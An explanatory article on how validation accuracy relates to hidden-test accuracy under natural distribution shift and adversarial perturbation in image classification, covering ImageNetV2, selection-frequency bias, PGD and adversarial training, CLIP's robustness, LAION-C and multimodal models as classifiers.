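# Natural distribution shift and adversarial robustness in image classification: what validation sets can predict about hidden tests

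## What do validation accuracy, natural shift and adversarial robustness mean?

Image classification is the task of assigning a label, such as "lighthouse" or "dragonfly", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a developer fits to a large collection of labelled pictures. The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of pictures that get the right label. Networks that are very accurate on pictures resembling their training examples are often less accurate on pictures gathered in another way. A difference between the processes that produced the training and test pictures is called a distribution shift.

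Adversarial robustness is a separate property: a classifier's ability to correctly label images that have been altered on purpose, often by amounts too small to notice, to make that particular classifier get them wrong. Developers have a practical reason to ask whether it predicts accuracy under distribution shift, because they can measure it with a trained network and some labelled images, but may not have access to the hidden test images until the final evaluation.

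### Validation accuracy and the hidden test

A developer normally splits the labelled images into a training set, used to fit the model's weights, and a validation set, used to choose between models or settings. The developer keeps the validation images out of training because a large network can memorise the images it trains on, so its score on those is a poor guide to its score on new ones. A hidden test set contains other labelled images that the developer cannot see. Someone else runs the chosen model on them and reports the final score.

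The literature uses these names more loosely. Much of it uses ImageNet, a benchmark of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and most papers both develop and test their models on ImageNet's public validation images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for these images. A reported "standard test accuracy" on ImageNet is usually a validation accuracy in the sense used here.

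Statistically, each labelled image is a random draw. Let P be the distribution behind the training and validation images, a distribution over pairs (x, y) of an image and its correct label. The quantity of interest for a classifier f is its expected accuracy under P:

$$\mathrm{acc}_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,f(x)=y\,]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has P itself. Validation accuracy is an estimate of it from n images:

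$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_P(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\,f(x_i)=y_i\,]$$

The estimate is quite precise at the usual validation set sizes. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point to either side. This assumes that the model was developed without using the validation images. A developer who tries two hundred models on the same images and keeps the best one will tend to choose a model that scored well partly by luck, so its score will be a little high.

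Let Q be the distribution behind the hidden test set, so that the final score estimates acc_Q(f). If Q equals P, validation accuracy estimates acc_Q(f) too. If Q differs from P, collecting more validation images from P only makes the estimate of acc_P(f) more precise. A developer who only has to choose a model can still rely on validation accuracy if the model with the highest accuracy under P also has the highest under Q, even if every model scores fifteen points lower under Q.

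P and Q are idealisations, and Recht and colleagues admit that real datasets usually lack a precise definition of either. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, calls the boundary between "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" images arbitrary. On this view, every image outside the training set is out of distribution, and distance from the training images is a poor guide to difficulty. Two photographs of one object from different angles can share almost no pixel values and still be easy to classify, while two nearly identical images can have different labels. The objection is fair against sorting single images into "in" and "out", but it is weaker against using P and Q as names for two collection procedures. Comparing a validation score with a hidden test score requires only the second use.

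### Natural and synthetic shift

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides distribution shifts by how the test images were produced. A natural shift consists only of unmodified images, such as new photographs from another source. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing images with noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial perturbations. Synthetic shifts are easier to produce and to specify exactly, but natural shifts are closer to what a deployed classifier encounters.

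Six test sets for ImageNet classifiers recur in this literature:

- ImageNetV2 is a set of 10,000 new photographs, for which Recht and colleagues repeated the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as they could.
- ObjectNet, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, has 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints; 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's.
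- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions (paintings, embroidery, toys, tattoos and so on) of 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered mainly from Flickr.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each ImageNet class, from image searches by Wang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*.
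- ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unmodified images from 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because a standard network, ResNet-50, got them wrong.
- ImageNet-C applies 15 types of algorithmic corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images; it comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

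ImageNet-C is synthetic and the other five count as natural, though the division is imperfect. "Natural" here means unmodified, so an image of an embroidered strawberry counts, even though ImageNet's original annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings. ImageNet-Sketch only partly fits this definition, because its makers flipped and rotated some sketches to fill classes that had too few images. ImageNet-A contains no computed perturbations, despite the word "adversarial" in its paper's title.

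Comparing accuracy on one of these sets with accuracy on ImageNet requires two precautions. If the new set covers only some of the classes, the ImageNet score must come from the same classes. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the shift with the effect of an easier or harder list of labels. The new labels must also be right, because a correct answer on a mislabelled picture is counted as an error. Taori and colleagues therefore restrict their natural shifts to sets that people have reviewed. Human accuracy on ImageNet-A is roughly 90% by its creators' estimate, so most of its pictures are hard for networks but not for people.

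### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, computed so that a particular model misclassifies x + δ. The size of the change is usually limited by a perturbation budget ε in some norm, written ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel value may change by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε, so a perturbation can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

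An attack budget can only be interpreted together with its norm. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, and Taori and colleagues attack their models with ℓ∞ budgets up to 2/255 and ℓ2 budgets up to 0.5. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values. Changing all of them by 2/255 gives a change of Euclidean length about 3, which is six times the larger ℓ2 budget even though 2/255 is less than 0.5. Neither norm models human vision well. For example, most people can't see that a picture has shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift can be a very large change in ℓ∞.

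For a linear classifier, we can calculate the effect of an attack exactly. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the model's score is w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. The margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the model is right. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change each coordinate of x by at most ε, and lowers the margin most by moving every coordinate the full ε in the direction that reduces it. Each coordinate then lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, so the total drop is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

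For weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and an image whose label is +1, the worst perturbation is (−ε, +ε, −ε), which lowers the margin by ε(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = ε. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, an image with a margin of 0.02 drops to −0.011 and is misclassified, while one with a margin of 0.05 drops to 0.019 and is still classified correctly. Both count equally toward clean accuracy because the model classified both correctly before the perturbation.

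The effect is small with three inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that it grows with the number of inputs, even if the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays the same. With 150,528 inputs and weights of typical size 0.01, the same ε shifts the score by about 47. Random noise of the same size per pixel mostly cancels out and would typically shift the score by about 0.12. In one experiment, a linear model (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after an attack with a budget of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are locally close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

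For a deep network no formula gives the worst perturbation, so the attacker has to search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that is large when the model's output is wrong. In the ℓ∞ version it goes like this:

1. Hold the trained weights fixed. Take an image x with label y and start from a random point within ε of x.
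2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a step α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from its original in x. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and give the result to the model. If the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded.

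One round of the middle steps is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\;x+\varepsilon]}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\right)$$

where θ stands for the weights and L for the loss. A single step of size ε from x itself is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is exact for the linear model above. It is often weak against deep networks, and the lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, strongly discourage relying on it.

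Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked the same network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45.8% against twenty. Every such figure is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because an attack can fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists. The paper gives some reason to think that PGD comes close to the worst case, since about 100,000 random restarts per image, on a handful of images, led to very similar final losses. The restarts could still have missed an isolated perturbation with a higher loss.

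That network had been through adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed against the current model. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attack solves the inner maximization, and training solves the outer minimization. The developer draws a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels, and repeats with a new batch. This is a kind of data augmentation that uses the worst alteration found instead of a random one. Danskin's theorem justifies updating on the worst point if the loss is smooth enough and the attack finds the true maximum. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, but the training loss still falls.

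Adversarial training with seven PGD steps requires seven additional gradient computations for every update, and it tends to lower ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for a wide network with ordinary training. Training with random noise takes less computation but protects much less. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut the error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. The one-step attack is weak, so the 17.9% makes adversarial training look more robust than it is, but training with noise failed even against this attack.

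### An average and a worst case

In the notation above, adversarial accuracy estimates

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}[\,f(x+\delta)=y\,]\right]$$

and Q appears nowhere in it. Accuracy on a naturally shifted test set is an average over a fixed collection of new images, the same for every model. Adversarial accuracy starts from the old images, looks for the worst point in a tiny region around each, and has to do so afresh for every model. The dependence on the model is strong. The digit network that got 89.4% of the images perturbed against itself wrong got only 40.9% wrong when Goodfellow and colleagues had computed the perturbations against its adversarially trained counterpart.

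The distinction between average-case and worst-case performance is separate from the one between natural and synthetic images. ImageNet-C is synthetic, but its corruptions don't depend on the model being tested, and Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average-case performance to distinguish it from worst-case adversarial robustness. Natural images can also be scored by the worst case. For two test sets made from video, Taori and colleagues group each frame with its near neighbours and count only the model's answer on the frame where it does worst.

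Adversarial robustness does not imply robustness to natural shift. A network whose answer stays constant within 8/255 of every validation photograph of a lighthouse may still fail on a cartoon of a lighthouse, or on another lighthouse in fog, because both images lie far outside those small regions. Any link between the two kinds of robustness depends on what networks learn as they become robust, so it has to be tested by experiment. Taori and colleagues compared 204 models and found a link that was weak at best.

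### Effective and relative robustness

Accuracy under shift depends on both how accurate a classifier is in general and how robust it is to the shift. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B has 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A, so A seems more robust.

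To separate the two effects they first fit a baseline β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a given standard accuracy. They fit it on models that had no special treatment for robustness. With acc₁ for accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ for accuracy on the shifted one, the effective robustness of a model f is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

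Effective robustness is zero for a model on the trend and positive for a model above it. For example, Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line for ImageNetV2 in which shifted accuracy is 1.11 times standard accuracy minus 20.2 points. This line predicts shifted accuracies of 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B, so A has an effective robustness of +6.4 points and B of −3.7. Taori and colleagues fit their line on a transformed scale, so their values would differ somewhat.

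Relative robustness compares a model with its own earlier self. If f′ is the model that results from applying some intervention, such as adversarial training, to f, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful robustness intervention needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive. Suppose a model starts on the line, with 80% standard and 68.6% shifted accuracy, and an intervention takes it to 65% and 55%. The line predicts 52% shifted accuracy for a 65% model, so effective robustness is +3, but relative robustness is −13.6 because shifted accuracy has fallen by that many points. If the intervention instead takes the model to 84% and 73%, relative robustness is +4.4, but effective robustness is zero because the new model is still on the line. Its shifted accuracy rose only as much as its better standard accuracy predicts, and a bigger network or longer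 training might have done the same.

The requirement suits researchers who want to know whether a technique improves robustness in particular. For a developer facing a hidden test, acc₂ alone decides the result, so B beats A. Effective robustness still matters to the developer because it affects whether clean validation accuracy ranks the candidates correctly. If the baseline rises with standard accuracy, only differences in ρ can make that ranking wrong. A's ρ is about 10 points higher than B's, but its acc₂ is still one point lower.

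## Why does accuracy fall on a new test set?

Suppose a model scores 80% on the validation set and 70% on the hidden test set. The missing ten points can come from chance, from overuse of the validation set, or from a real difference between P and Q. Recht and colleagues separate these causes by inserting the two expected accuracies between the two measured ones:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_P(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_Q(f)=\underbrace{\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_P(f)-\mathrm{acc}_P(f)}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}_P(f)-\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)}_{\text{distribution shift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_Q(f)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

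They call the overfitting term the adaptivity gap, because it grows when developers adapt their models to one fixed set of images.

### How each cause would show itself

Sampling error can be estimated from the number of test images. With 10,000 images, even a 99.99% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about two percentage points to either side. Sampling error is also about as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and it shrinks as the test set grows.

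Overfitting to the validation set comes from keeping the model with the best score, which is usually partly luck. Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, derive a limit on this effect. If s is the scale of the random error in one score and a developer checks M models, the winning score exceeds the best true accuracy, on average, by at most

$$s\sqrt{2\ln M}$$

For accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, s is at most 0.22 points, so a thousand checks inflate the winning score by at most 0.8 points, and a million checks by at most 1.2. With 500 validation images, the limit for a thousand checks is 8.3 points. Pintelas and Livieris's inequality gives an upper limit on the inflation, although they describe the inflation as growing at least this fast. The inequality also assumes that no model depends on earlier scores. ImageNet researchers spent years basing new models on what had scored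 well before, which can lead to faster overfitting than the formula allows.

Comparing many models is a better way to tell overfitting from distribution shift than testing one. Recent models follow more rounds of tuning on the same validation images, so overfitting should inflate their validation scores the most. On new images, they would then lose more accuracy than older models, and some older models would overtake them. A distribution shift would lower the accuracy of both old and new models, by an amount that depends on how researchers collected the new images.

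Testing the models on a fresh sample from P would expose overfitting without introducing distribution shift. Recht and colleagues knew of no such sample for ImageNet, so they tried to make one.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet validation set

ImageNet's creators searched the photo site Flickr for each class and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the results that showed it. Recht and colleagues did the same, using the documented search queries and keeping only photographs from a similar upload period, because objects such as mobile phones have changed a lot since then. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the name and definition of one class, and selected every picture that contained it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

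People select obvious pictures more often than doubtful ones, so the new set needed the same mix of the two as the old set. To measure that mix, Recht and colleagues placed at least six original validation pictures in every grid. They estimated the distribution of selection frequencies in each class and drew ten new pictures per class to match it. They then checked the new set and removed pictures with wrong labels.

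Accuracy on the 10,000 new pictures was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original validation set. Recht and colleagues put the loss at roughly five years of progress on the benchmark. Their results for eight of the models, from a method that predates deep networks (Fisher vectors) to the best networks of 2018, were:

| Model | ImageNet validation (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, old → new |
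|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 11.9 | 23 → 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 11.8 | 30 → 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

The drop is far too large to be sampling error, and the order of the models hardly changed. The changes at the top were between near ties. NASNet was 0.4 points behind PNASNet on the old set and level with it on the new one. AlexNet, from 2012, lost more accuracy than the networks of 2018, although the later networks had years of extra tuning. Gains on the old set also carried over in full, since the line Recht and colleagues fitted has a slope of 1.11, or 1.11 points gained on the new set for each point gained on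 the old. If the models had overfitted to the old set, some of the recent gains would have vanished on the new one.

The result was the same on CIFAR-10, where overfitting seemed more likely because experiments on its small images take little compute and many groups had tuned models on them. Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new images, and two of the researchers took the role of the original student labellers. The best network's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while the accuracy of an older method built on random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

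Recht and colleagues concede that this test would not detect overfitting if reusing the validation set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the order would stay the same and later models would still look better. They also suggest two reasons why researchers might have overfitted so little. Publishing mainly the improvements limits how much information about the test set leaks into new models. The networks that people train may also be too similar for one to exploit the quirks of a test set much more than another.

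### Harder pictures and a noisy measurement

Distribution shift was then the main remaining explanation, and Recht and colleagues looked for it in the human annotation step. They built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, using pictures that were easier to recognise. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they took the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original validation set. The choice of pictures therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the least and most accurate convolutional networks newer than AlexNet.

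This was still puzzling, because the matched set should have been about as hard as the original. Its average selection frequency was even slightly higher, at 73% compared with 71%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the explanation in the matching itself, which they compare to matching coins. If you flip a large pile of fair coins ten times each, about one in a thousand will land heads every time, just like a coin rigged to always land heads. If you flip those matching fair coins again, they will land heads only about half the time.

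Selection frequencies from ten workers are noisy in the same way. The Flickr candidates were mostly unfiltered, so many had low true selection frequencies, while ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. If a Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture both score 0.7 with ten workers, the Flickr picture's score is more likely to be higher than its true selection frequency. Matching pictures by score therefore tends to pair ImageNet pictures with harder Flickr ones.

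Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model. Let the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr, with density p_Flickr, and a Beta(α+1, β) distribution in ImageNet, with density p_ImageNet. If n workers judge each picture, the matched set has the density

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

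where s is now the true selection frequency. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the matched set is distributed like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. Forty workers would reduce the Flickr part to 9%, but no finite number of workers would remove it.

They then measured the real pictures again, with 40 workers per picture and stricter worker screening. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were in fact harder for people. The original data show the same bias, so the change of workers does not explain this reversal. Matching with five workers instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points. In another check, workers whose answers were not used in the matching selected the matched pictures 2 to 3 points less often than workers whose answers were used.

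Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the bias by reweighting ImageNetV2 so that its selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Using the raw 40-worker measurements reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those measurements also contain some noise. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, brought the gap to 4.6 points, and an explicit statistical model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. On that last estimate, selection frequency accounts for about 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

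Those 8.1 points still come from a distribution shift, since ImageNetV2 contains harder pictures than ImageNet. The correction identifies what shifted and shows that the matching procedure caused it. It also limits how much of the drop overfitting can explain. Engstrom and colleagues cannot divide the remaining 3.6 points between overfitting and other shifts, but overfitting can account for more than 3.6 points only if the other shifts made the new pictures easier.

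P and Q include labels as well as pictures, so the gap widens if the new set has more wrong labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the entire ImageNet validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. For ImageNetV2, they looked at pictures on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the ImageNetV2 label 11.2% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the corrected labels on ImageNet. They infer from the difference that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 pictures have wrong labels. This lower bound is doubtful because ImageNetV2's pictures are harder, and the two models may share more mistakes on them. Each picture also has only one label, so a correct answer about a second object contradicts the label even when the label is right.

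### A shift is relative to the training data

ImageNet-Sketch is a distribution shift for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but it may not be for one trained on millions of drawings. This difference seldom mattered when nearly all the models in these comparisons had trained on ImageNet, though Taori and colleagues had already found some benefit from larger training sets.

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which consists of one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that an image and its caption would produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a lighthouse", one for each class, and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the developer doesn't need to train the model on labelled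 examples of the classes.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list the scores of OpenAI's CLIP beside those of versions they trained themselves. Their training data came from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, which they halved by removing near-copies. All the models have the same architecture, and the scores are percentages:

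| Training data | ImageNet validation | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 63.4 | 56.0 | 44.1 | 31.4 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| 200 million LAION images | 62.1 | 54.2 | 44.8 | 21.7 | 72.6 | 48.6 |
| The same plus ImageNet's training images | 68.7 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 23.3 | 72.9 | 50.2 |

At the time, a network trained only on ImageNet with 68% validation accuracy would typically have scored about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. OpenAI's CLIP scored three times that with a lower validation accuracy. Its advantage was smaller on ImageNetV2, where it lost 7.4 points but still scored about six points higher than the linear fit by Recht and colleagues predicted. Some loss is to be expected if the new images are simply harder, because difficulty affects a model whatever it was trained on.

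Accuracy on a new test set depends greatly on the training data. Adding ImageNet's training images raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet's validation images and 5.5 on ImageNetV2, even though they made up less than 1% of the enlarged collection. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch and fell by 0.8 on ObjectNet. According to a summary by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Alex Fang and colleagues compared possible causes of CLIP's robustness in 2022, including the captions and the training objective, and found that differences in the training data played a key role.

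*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still uses the older terms, treating ImageNet as in-distribution for CLIP and ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A as natural shifts.

### Had CLIP already seen similar images?

Training images collected from the web can include copies of test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of the sketches least similar to any training image. This suggested that CLIP did well on sketches because it had trained on very similar ones.

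Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether close lookalikes of the test images explain CLIP's advantage by removing them from LAION and training again. They measured the similarity of two images by the angle between their embeddings from an existing CLIP model. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than its closest match in ImageNet's training set, which removed 8.3 million images in total. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 30 points above the 14% expected from a network trained on ImageNet. When they removed the lookalikes for all six test sets at once, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was 44.1%. They concluded that close lookalikes explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

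Their method left many other drawings in the training data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats. A model might learn what drawings look like from the cat sketches and what dogs look like from photographs, and then combine the two.

A year later, several of the same researchers removed the whole style instead of individual lookalikes (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. Photographs counted as natural, while drawings and other pictures with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. By a strict standard, at least 6.4% of the training images in the 2023 experiment were still renditions after the lookalikes were removed. By the same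 standard, only 0.4% of ImageNet's training images were renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all natural, and compared it with a CLIP model trained on 57 million random LAION images. On five test sets of photographs, the two models scored about the same on average, 36.9% and 37.6%. On seven test sets of renditions, the model trained on natural images scored 22.0% and the LAION model 40.7%. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised the score on renditions to 40.5% without lowering the score on photographs. The pattern was stable for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so they expect it to hold for larger ones.

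The two experiments' measurements are compatible. CLIP needs to have seen drawings, but not a near-copy of the test sketch. The 2024 paper calls CLIP's performance on renditions an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation, which seems right if the claim is that photographs alone taught it to recognise drawings. The description fits less well with CLIP's ability to recognise a drawn dog after seeing drawn cats, which would be useful to a developer whose hidden test contains drawings. The model trained without renditions also kept CLIP's advantage on photographic shifts such as ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. That result is harder to interpret, because odd angles and cluttered rooms are common in web photographs and nobody has a classifier that could remove them all.

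### LAION-C

Synthetic shifts have the same problem, since web images already include blur, noise and compression damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how models trained on web images cope with unfamiliar distortions. They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, each at five intensities, and applied them to ImageNet validation images grouped into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair. They tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset.

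One check on whether LAION-C's distortions were unfamiliar is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the average and spread of the features that a network computes for them. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. These distances depend on the features computed by the network used, a CLIP model, and a large distance doesn't rule out similar images on the web. LAION-C also separated the models better. Among nine models trained on LAION data, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on older test sets.

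Low accuracy could have meant that the distortions destroy the picture. Li and colleagues therefore took a large model that scored 99.8% on the undistorted pictures and trained it further on 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same distortions:

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces tiles with small pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
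| Vertical lines | redraws it as bent vertical line segments | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | displaces strips of the image and its colour channels | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | alternates bright and dark squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | covers it with squares, circles and stars | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The distorted images retained enough information for a model familiar with the distortions to classify them. Familiarity alone raised accuracy on the images with stickers by 43 points, even though the underlying pictures were of the same kind before and after.

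Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials of the same task in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best model matched the best person on the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line pictures, and did far better on the other three distortions, though people beat every model when the vertical lines were strongest. Earlier studies of this type had found people well ahead, so the result is some evidence that models trained on web images generalise to unfamiliar distortions. The models don't seem to generalise in the way people do, however, because their mistakes differ from people's. On an index of how far two observers make the same mistakes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, models and people scored between 0 and 0.4.

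### Multimodal models in 2026

Current general-purpose models, which take images and text and reply in text, have also been trained on enormous and mostly undisclosed datasets, so outsiders often cannot check whether a given test set is a distribution shift for them. One response, *OODBench* (February 2026), is a mostly automatic method for building out-of-distribution tests for such models.

The accuracy of multimodal large language models is hard to measure even on the original ImageNet images, because the models can answer with words that are not among the 1,000 class names. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared several ways of scoring the answers. The open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when any answer outside the list counted as wrong, 52.7% when the researchers replaced such answers with the nearest class name,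 and 62.0% when the model named the object freely and the researchers matched its answer to a class afterwards. This 18.6-point difference is larger than the whole drop on ImageNetV2, so comparing two test sets is only informative if both use the same scoring.

The original labels also favour models trained on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues found that correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a network fine-tuned on ImageNet, stayed at about 91%. On single-label pictures where the original and corrected labels disagree, GPT-5.4 was right 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 35.6%. EVA-02 had learned from labels made in the same way as the original ones, including their errors. Part of GPT-5.4's apparent weakness on ImageNet came from a mismatch with those labels.

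Volkov and colleagues also marked the validation pictures that show a toy, a drawing or some other rendition of an object. On the 410 such pictures with a single label, GPT-5.4 scored 2.3 points lower than on single-label pictures overall, and EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, scored 9.8 points lower. EfficientNetV2 was still more accurate on renditions, at 79.0% compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4, because its score on single-label pictures overall was higher. With 410 pictures, each score on renditions has a margin of error of about four points. EfficientNetV2's drop is well outside that margin, but GPT-5.4's drop could be due to chance.

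## When does validation still pick the best model?

A developer can use validation images to estimate how accurate a model will be on the hidden test, or to decide which of several candidates to submit. A distribution shift can spoil the estimate without affecting the decision, and it can also do the opposite. Here are three invented models and two invented hidden tests:

| Model | Validation (%) | Distant test (%) | Close test (%) |
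|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 75 | 86 |
| Y | 89 | 74 | 87 |
| Z | 88 | 73 | 88 |

On the distant test, every model loses 15 points, so validation accuracy is a poor estimate of test accuracy, but X is still the best model. On the close test, the models lose only two points on average. A developer who relies on validation would submit X in both cases, but on the close test it is the worst of the three models, two points behind Z.

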